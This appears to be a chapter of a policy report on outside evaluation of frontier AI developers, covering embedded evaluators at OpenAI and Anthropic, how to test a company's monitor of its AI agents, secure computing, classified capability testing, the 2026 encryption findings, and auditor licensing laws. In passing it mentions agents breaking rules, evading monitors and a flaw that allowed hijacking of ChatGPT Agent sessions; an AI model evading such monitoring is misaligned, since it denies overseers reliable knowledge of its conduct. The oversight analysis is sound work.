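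Transluce says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

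*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was complaining publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the work. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, who wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, the assessment leaves out much of what Apollo set out to examine, because internal use was one of its four subjects. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work publicly, so readers of its eventual reports will at least know about the dispute.

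Anthropic's record is harder to judge. METR's eleven-week assessment there, published in early November, must have started before Amodei made his pledge, and the pledge was for an ongoing arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has since partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. A contractor the developer picks is a second party, so the partnership would fulfil the pledge only if Accenture controlled what it examined and published.

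### A dispute over logs

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches at least 99% of serious rule-breaking by the AI agents its staff use. It gives an evaluator all 400 sessions that the monitor flagged in its product division last month, and she finds real violations in 20 of them. These sessions can't show what the monitor missed, so she asks for a random sample of 3,000 of the division's 500,000 unflagged sessions and a similar sample from the research division. The developer objects that the logs contain customers' data and unreleased research.

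Under terms like Transluce's, she raises this with her contact at the company, then its executives, and then the board's committee. The committee lets her read the product division's sessions once staff have removed the customers' details, but not the research division's. She reads all 3,000 and finds no violations.

This result is weak evidence about the monitor's catch rate. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged sessions, or 500 sessions, could still contain a violation. The monitor caught 20, so its catch rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 100%. The evaluator asks to stage some violations herself, and the monitor flags all 300. By the same rule, its miss rate is at most about 1% for violations like the ones she staged.

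Her report gives a separate finding for each division. The evidence supports the developer's claim in the product division, for the kinds of violation she tried, but is insufficient in the research division. She also records her request for the logs, the developer's reasons for objecting, and the committee's decision to uphold the objection.

If her contract allowed only "pass" or "fail", she would have to guess about the research division. She would either reward the developer for withholding the logs or accuse it of a fault that nobody had shown. Apollo may soon actually face this choice, since EconoTimes reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

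If evaluators can report "insufficient evidence", a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to withhold the logs, because it would rather have its claim left unresolved than refuted. The report should therefore give the cause of each gap in the evidence, since a refusal means something different from a lack of time. Anyone who relies on the report should also treat an unresolved claim as unproven. For example, if a ministry requires evidence of a 99% catch rate before it buys a system, the developer gains nothing by withholding the logs.

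The committee is also a weak point in this procedure. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is independent of the company's managers but belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An evaluator who disagrees with the committee's decision can state publicly that the restriction affected her conclusions, but she still won't get the logs. Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to go to a government body if the developer's governance fails to resolve them.

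### Protecting a developer's secrets

Embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or see work outside their assignment, so developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries that manage this risk. In US patent cases, reviewers read the other side's source code on that side's secured computers, which log every inspection, and they can't take copies away. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. An AI developer can likewise lend evaluators its own devices and check what they take off the premises.

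A developer can also vet the evaluators and ask them not to join a competitor for a set period. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year after leaving the job before they take paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an embedded evaluator might be less likely to take secrets to a rival than an employee who can resign and join one. But developers shouldn't use vetting to choose lenient evaluators. OpenAI has to approve each person Transluce embeds, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce could guard against misuse of this power by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and on which of these grounds.

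Working on site can be safer than testing remotely, because remote evaluators need login details that someone could steal and use to access the model.

Redaction rules determine how much of this work the public sees. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow only time-limited redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an evaluator learns inside the company. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

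The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results about internal-only models. These could include OpenAI's most capable models, and Charnock and colleagues consider embedded assessments especially suitable for examining the risk from a company's internal use of AI. The board's committee will receive the full findings, so someone with authority over the company will know about any problems Transluce finds in these models, but the public won't.

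Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. These might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but they would also give it a veto over the whole report, so readers would see mostly the assessments that went well.

### Testing without showing the test or the model

Evaluators, like developers, have material to keep confidential, but running a held-out test set on a developer's computers normally means giving the developer the questions. Secure computing lets the two sides run a test together without revealing their material to each other.

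One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer's hardware that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program to run the test. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the program inside the enclave, so both can confirm it is the one they chose. The developer then sends in its model and the evaluator sends in her questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The program runs the test, releases the results they agreed to share, and deletes the rest. Both sides have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from enclaves.

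Secure multi-party computation relies on mathematics instead of sealed hardware. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking parts and gives one part to the other side. Suppose the evaluator's secret is 7, the developer's is 3, and they want the total. They agree to keep only the last two digits of every sum.

Sums here keep only their last two digits, so 107 counts as 7. The evaluator splits her number, 7, into 62, which she picks at random, and 45, because 62 + 45 = 107. She sends 62 to the developer and keeps 45. The developer splits 3 into 81 and 22, because 81 + 22 = 103, then sends 81 to the evaluator and keeps 22. The evaluator adds the two parts she holds and gets 45 + 81 = 126, which counts as 26. The developer gets 62 + 22 = 84. They exchange these results and add them to get 26 + 84 = 110, which counts as 10, the sum of 7 and 3.

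Neither side sent its secret to the other. In this small example, each side can work out the other's number by subtracting its own from 10, but a single score for hundreds of answers would reveal far less. Multiplication requires extra messages between the two sides, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it writes, so this method is far slower than running the model normally.

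Neither method by itself proves that the developer supplied the model it sells. The developer could submit a more cautious version. An enclave can publish a fingerprint of the model it tested, but someone with access to the live system still has to compare that fingerprint with the model customers use.

The evaluator should also make sure the agreed program gives her the model's raw answers. With only a score, she can't discover the kind of grading error that affected the triage replication. Because the program is agreed in advance, secure computing is better for rerunning an established test than for an open-ended investigation, in which each answer may suggest a new question.

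### Is access evidence?

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a common objection to the September pledges. An evaluator may have a desk, a laptop and thousands of documents and still learn little about whether a safety claim is true. In the dispute over logs, reading 3,000 sessions barely tested the developer's claim, but staging 300 violations tested it well. The number of documents an evaluator saw or weeks she spent in the building is therefore a poor measure of her work.

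Access produces evidence when the evaluator uses it for a test that the claim could fail. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases assessments on such tests. The developer states its safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Access is no less important for that, because without some way into the research division, no method could have tested the claim there.

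Kalkar and colleagues object to embedding for a different reason. They worry that it makes evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal and serves developers more than the organisations and people who use their products. Their warning about where money and attention are going is fair. A hospital will learn nothing about triage from Apollo's work on subversion. It would need an evaluation of the chatbot in its own setting, and businesses that use other companies' AI rarely have the information they would need from the developer to carry one out. But a hospital couldn't discover that a developer's internal agents were evading their monitors. The Forum's letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider outside scrutiny, which seems right.

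### Researchers nobody invited

Some outside evaluators don't ask the developer first. The Mount Sinai team chose its own cases and published results that OpenAI disputed. At a workshop described by CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, Rumman Chowdhury argued that third-party evaluators can bring more depth, breadth and independence than companies that "write their own tests". Chowdhury runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and is one of Kalkar's co-authors.

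Uninvited researchers have little protection. A developer can close their accounts, and its terms of use may forbid the testing they want to do. In the US they may also break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who shows that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

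A legal safe harbour would fill some of these gaps. The developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed published rules, such as staying out of other people's data, reporting dangerous flaws privately first and leaving harmful instructions out of their papers. It would also need to promise not to suspend their accounts, since a suspension can end a study as effectively as a lawsuit. In its letter, the Forum asks for embedded evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, but an uninvited researcher has no contract that could include this protection.

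It is hard to tell researchers from attackers, because both may try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. If the developer decides who counts as a researcher, it can exclude its critics. A university or public institute could vouch for researchers instead, and anyone whose account the developer closes by mistake could appeal. A developer can also withdraw a voluntary promise of access after an embarrassing study, whereas a law would bind every company.

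Even with full legal protection, an uninvited researcher can usually only ask the system questions and read its answers. She could show that a chatbot tells emergency patients to stay home, but she couldn't find out whether the company already knew.

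## How can AI be tested when the test material is secret or dangerous?

An uninvited researcher testing whether a chatbot could help someone smuggle nuclear material wouldn't know what to ask. Useful questions would be about the obstacles that stop smugglers, which governments keep secret. Even the questions alone would be sensitive, because they would show a smuggler which obstacles the government considers important.

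Testing an AI model on secret or dangerous material requires the government's knowledge to write the test and access to the developer's model. The few people who could judge the model's answers mostly work for the government or used to, and they need a security clearance (official permission to see classified material). A workable test has to involve the government, the developer and these experts without exposing the government's secrets or the developer's model. It should also give the public some reason to believe the result.

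### A test from start to finish

Suppose a border agency wants to test a new model for this risk. The agency and the developer first sign an agreement. It specifies the model version, who may see the results, who decides what to publish, and what the developer must do if the model gives dangerous help. Without that last term, the agency could learn that the model is dangerous and have no right to act.

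The agency then recruits experts with security clearances, such as former inspectors. People who trained together may share blind spots, so some experts should come from another agency or a national laboratory.

The experts write the tasks and the criteria for judging answers, working separately at first to measure how far they agree. They also write harmless stand-in tasks that call for similar skills. If the stand-ins measure the same thing as the real tasks, models that do well on one set should also do well on the other. When the results match in this way, the agency can use the stand-ins for routine testing and publish some of them.

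Finding a place to run the test is difficult, because either the government's questions or the developer's weights normally have to leave their owner's computers. A secure enclave could protect both, or the developer could bring a copy of the model to a classified facility and watch the staff delete it afterwards.

The detailed results are classified, so the engineers who have to fix the model may not be allowed to read them. Some engineers can get clearances. The experts can also write a second version of the results that describes the kind of request the model should refuse without explaining why it is dangerous. After the fix, the experts retest the model the developer intends to release. They need new tasks because the developer has learned something about the old ones.

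Finally, the agency publishes a summary. Attackers could learn which model to use from a precise score for one that failed, but if the agency published only passes, they could infer the failures from the missing summaries. The agency could instead publish every summary on a set schedule, after the developer has fixed the fault or withdrawn the model.

| Step | What an outsider can check | What she must take on trust |
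|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The terms, if the parties publish them | That there are no others |
| Cleared experts | Their number and fields | Their competence and independence |
| Task writing | The method, the agreement coefficient and some stand-in tasks | The real tasks and criteria |
| Secure test | The stated model version and dates | That the test ran as described, on the model that went on sale |
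| Classified results | Almost nothing | The scores and their interpretation |
| Fix and retest | How the released model handles harmless requests on the subject | That the fix works on dangerous ones |
| Public summary | Whether its numbers support its claims | That it leaves out nothing important |

The numbers in a summary can still be useful. If the agency reports that the model failed all 60 tasks, a reader can use the rule of three to conclude that its success rate on similar tasks is probably no higher than 5%. If the agency says only that the model "poses no significant risk", the reader can't tell how many tasks the experts tried.

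### A safeguard built from classified knowledge

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on part of this problem. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. The agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. Anthropic used the list to write artificial prompts, and the classifier sorted about 96% of them correctly in early tests. The company then began using the classifier on real conversations with Claude.

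Anthropic's engineers could use the list without knowing all the secrets behind it, which avoids much of the difficulty with classified results. But the 96% applies to artificial prompts, and a real smuggler might word a request differently. Outsiders can also check only whether the classifier blocks harmless requests, such as a question about how reactors work. To check whether it misses dangerous requests, a tester has to know what they look like, so the public depends on the agency and the company for the more important error rate.

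### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

A model that answers hard questions about dangerous viruses may still not help someone with no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a laboratory either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. The tasks required skills that someone could misuse. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

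The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. With about 76 people per group and a 7% success rate without AI, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the models raised the rate to at least about 22%. The AI group also did slightly better on most individual tasks, which is consistent with a modest benefit.

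The result is weak evidence about models released since then. Such a trial takes months to run and publish, and developers replace their models faster than that. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might get more from a model because they already have the manual skills. The trial's lasting value is probably as a baseline. If researchers repeated it with a current model and a new control group, they could see whether the gap had changed. They could also check whether any quicker test, such as a written exam, predicts how well people perform in the lab. Bean and colleagues found that exams poorly predicted how well patients did with a chatbot, so exams may not predict lab performance well either.

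### Advice for a war that hasn't happened

In foreign policy and defence, even expert practitioners may have no correct answer to offer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts with those of language models in the same war game, about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts often agreed on the broad course of action, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model used and the wording of the instructions. When a model was asked to simulate a discussion among the players, the players agreed with one another far too easily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

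The experts in this study made decisions to be compared with the models' decisions, and did not grade the models' answers. This was sensible because a model that differs from the experts is not necessarily wrong. Kahneman and Klein would trust an expert's intuition only where the expert has had regular feedback, and nobody has had feedback on a war between these two countries. The models are now old, so the findings about their aggression may not apply to current ones.

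A defence ministry could get more from its practitioners by asking them what would make advice unacceptable. Former commanders might disagree about whether to send a ship but agree that a plan is useless if it leaves out the ship's travel time. They could also agree that an intelligence summary must not present a single source's guess as established fact. These criteria are easier to apply consistently than a general rating of strategic quality, and the ministry could publish many of them without revealing any plans.

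### The government's testers

In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which build on earlier partnerships. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and experts from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

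These arrangements cover the first four steps of the border agency's test fairly well, but the last three less well. NIST describes the product improvements that follow as voluntary. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that the centre's earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, made no provision for public transparency about the testing.

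The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), PBS News carried an Associated Press report that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A tester that is independent of the developer can still face pressure from politicians who want a model released or who dislike the company that made it.

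CAISSI also works with contractors. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help government agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. A shared benchmark should be useful to an agency without its own chemists.

Britain's AI Security Institute likewise tests models by agreement. No British law obliges a developer to give the institute an unreleased model or to fix the flaws it finds, but developers sometimes act on such findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half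 the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, and some led to changes. The public knows about these repairs from OpenAI's account. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent were also quick to fix, so they do not show whether a developer would voluntarily delay a release for months to remove a fault.

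### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

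The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service points out that the arrangement will therefore leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also does not require developers to fix anything. Its benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at biology would fall outside it.

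Developers may have less choice in practice than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". If this is right, developers must satisfy rules the public can't read.

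The agencies finished the framework by the August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders didn't know by then, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

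There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since its tasks could help attackers and developers who want to prepare their models for it. That reason hardly applies to the framework, because a hacker would learn nothing useful from a list of deadlines or a rule about who may appeal a decision.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the NSA's role, because the order also makes the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security responsible for developing the benchmark. But these are all government agencies, so the objection about outside validation stands. The Federation also criticises the lack of any public criteria for choosing the trusted partners, who get the most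 advanced models before anyone else.

One proposal is to have federally funded research centres act as assessors, and it names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and three others. These centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

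This would be a real improvement, particularly if the assessors wrote some of the tasks themselves. It would do less about pressure from the government. The centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor that depends on the department for its next contract might hesitate to say that the NSA's benchmark is badly designed. The contracts could protect assessors by fixing their funding for several years and guaranteeing their right to record a dissent.

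Staff at IAPS, a think tank, were more positive about the order. They wrote that it strengthened the partnership between government and industry and had begun to build institutions the country will need as AI improves. The Federation also wants to strengthen the process, so they disagree mainly about how much outside checking it needs.

### The encryption findings of 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps banking, messages and state secrets private, and in 2026 AI models began finding weaknesses in it. The first results were public. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, describes a strong attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. In November Anthropic published theoretical results on lattice cryptography,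 which some newer encryption relies on. It had first shown them to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

A different set of findings stayed secret. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice the same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

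Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly to newer algorithms. Both positions could be right if the danger is serious but not close, but outsiders did not have the evidence to tell.

In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their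 methods. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The statement doesn't mention any request to stop work. But two days earlier the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, had reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports that the Trump administration requested a pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on such reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The public therefore can't be sure what the agency asked for or whether the request was reasonable.

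Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing such research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially while others need time to repair them, but she argues that limiting disclosure is different from slowing discovery. Cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and the companies' joint statement cites it with approval.

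Goldwasser's objection seems right about a long pause, but a delay of a few weeks while the government works out what it has been told would be easier to justify. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, and research that nobody has done can't be stolen. If rivals were six months behind, a pause could also give defenders some of those six months. But replacing encryption takes much longer. Matishak and Martin note that federal agencies have until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. A short pause would cover little of that period, and a pause of several years would probably fail because other countries' researchers would catch up.

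### Could outsiders check a secret discovery?

Some discoveries are easy to check. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the system, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers secret keys. A company could also prove that such a method worked while keeping it secret. An outside cryptographer could generate a new key, keep the secret part and send the company the public part. If the company returned the secret part, she would know the attack was real without learning how it worked.

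This won't work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to finish. Green puts the AES result in this group. A proof that a computer can check may help, but an expert still has to read the theorem and confirm that it matches the company's claim. The secret findings may also be attacks that are too slow to finish. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. They might be able to demonstrate a method on deliberately shortened keys, but someone would need to see the method to judge whether it would also work on full-length ones.

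Anthropic's review group for the lattice results suggests a way to check secret findings. A few cryptographers from outside the company and the government could read the findings and publish a short statement saying whether the weaknesses are real, roughly how serious they are, and whether the official advice is adequate. More people would then be able to leak the method, but a handful of named experts would add little risk if many people at two companies and several agencies already know it.

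### When the tester wants the tool

The NSA may well be the agency best able to test a model's hacking and code-breaking skills, but it is also one of the organisations with the most use for them. Three days after signing the executive order, President Trump signed a memorandum that directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that tests a model it hopes to use might overlook faults because it wants the model soon, or exaggerate the danger to the public so that it can keep the model to itself.

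A code-breaking agency also has a reason to keep quiet about a weakness in encryption that its targets still use. In December 2026, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to stronger encryption, sooner than the companies expected, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it was keeping quiet. But outsiders can judge this only for the weaknesses the agency chose to mention.

Governments can reduce the conflict by separating the people who test a model from those who will use it, and by letting the testers take disagreements to cleared legislators. Several bills in Congress would go further and give some of this work to a new regulator. A second cleared team, from another agency or an allied country, could also test the same claim with its own tasks. If its result differed, the public summary could report the disagreement without revealing any of the tasks.

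Secrecy should also have an end date. On the day it finishes its full report, the border agency could publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short string of characters computed from the text. Software companies already do this with their files. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a long report, but changing even one word would produce a different string. When the agency declassified the report, perhaps ten years later, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody had rewritten the findings. This wouldn't protect anyone from a bad test today, but the testers would know that other experts would eventually read their work.

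## Who should license, pay and discipline outside evaluators?

The border agency in the smuggling example picks its own experts, pays them and can dismiss them. Most outside evaluators don't work for an agency like that. Almost anyone can set up as an AI auditor, and the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work".

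Fathom promotes one answer to this problem, the independent verification organization (IVO).

### How an IVO would work

Suppose a state requires independent verification for any chatbot that advises emergency patients, but not for one that drafts appointment letters. A state agency licenses several independent verification organisations (IVOs). One of them writes a plan that names the emergency chatbot's version, its users, the question and the evidence needed to answer it. The IVO then runs the tests and reports its findings for that version in that use. A hospital, insurer or court decides what to do with the findings. If the IVO's work is poor, the agency withdraws its licence.

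Kalkar and colleagues want to divide the work among different bodies. Lawmakers would choose which risks need checking, a standards body would say what a good check includes, an IVO would do the checking, and another body would inspect the IVO. This separation would keep an IVO from choosing its own customers by deciding which products need one. But most of these bodies either don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

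### What the laws require

California adopted two laws in September 2026. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire one. The other law, printed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors from 2029 to register before they sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

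Connecticut is running a pilot. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations, and a policy institute must evaluate the programme, according to an analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to be audited. Its SB 315 requires an independent audit every year from 2028 for developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

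The European Union relies on a voluntary agreement, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025). Companies that sign it get a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | Who must be evaluated | Who may evaluate | Which risks | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Any auditor can apply to become an IVO | Any risk from an AI system or model | A court may consider the audit as evidence |
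| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors | Whatever the relevant state law covers | Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration |
| Connecticut pilot | Nobody | Up to five approved organisations | Risks and harms the state specifies | Verified companies get support for their defence in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Competent auditors who are financially independent | Catastrophic risks | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
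| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | Qualified independent evaluators | Systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms | A recognised way to show compliance |

SB 813 became much weaker in the legislature. An intermediate version would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law has no commission or such standards. It sets out how the agency should choose evaluators but doesn't define a safe system.

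California's AB 1405 does more to control how auditors behave. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the past 12 months may not take part. Auditors must list the gaps in their access in each report and keep their evidence for ten years. They may not discuss employment with a company while auditing it. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there during the assessment, which would have broken this rule if the assessment had been a covered audit.

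The signed version of California's AB 1405 lets an auditor take a job with the company she audited as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version, archived as AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), would have made her wait 12 months. The auditor gives her report to the company, and the law doesn't require her or the company to publish it, so a hospital that wants to read it will have to ask the company.

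Registration does little to show that an auditor is competent. Auditors have to submit a description of their services, any certifications they hold and their standard procedure, but they don't have to pass a test. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must print their registration number on every advertisement, where a client could easily mistake it for one. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature because no objective standards existed for judging auditors. The objection had merit, although the Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits.

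The gap is more serious in Illinois, where audits will be mandatory. Kalkar and colleagues compared the laws and found that SB 315 gives no authority the job of licensing auditors. A developer could therefore hire any firm it can defend as competent and independent. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so someone harmed by a model can't sue under it. Advocates had also pushed for audits in California's and New York's frontier AI laws, but neither state kept the requirement.

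The EU code lets a signatory do without outside evaluators only if its model is at least as safe as a similar one whose risks are already well understood, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce. But the developer conducts the search, so it could avoid outside evaluation by searching half-heartedly unless the EU's AI Office checks.

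### What Congress might do

No federal law requires any of this. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have required IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department to assess large frontier developers every six months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

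The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

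In September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House preferred to let the industry police itself, and quoted one official as saying of the companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds". Any bill would need President Trump's signature, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse.

### When the developer picks and pays

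SB 813 lets an IVO take market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a developer whose chatbot fails the assessment can still pay the IVO in full and then decline to renew its contract the next year.

A developer can also shop around for a pass, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that five evaluators each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that can hire all five and publish only the best result has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of an undeserved pass, compared with 10% if it hires only one.

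Credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The ratings investors relied on were much too high, partly because the agencies misjudged the housing market and partly because banks tended to choose the most generous rating.

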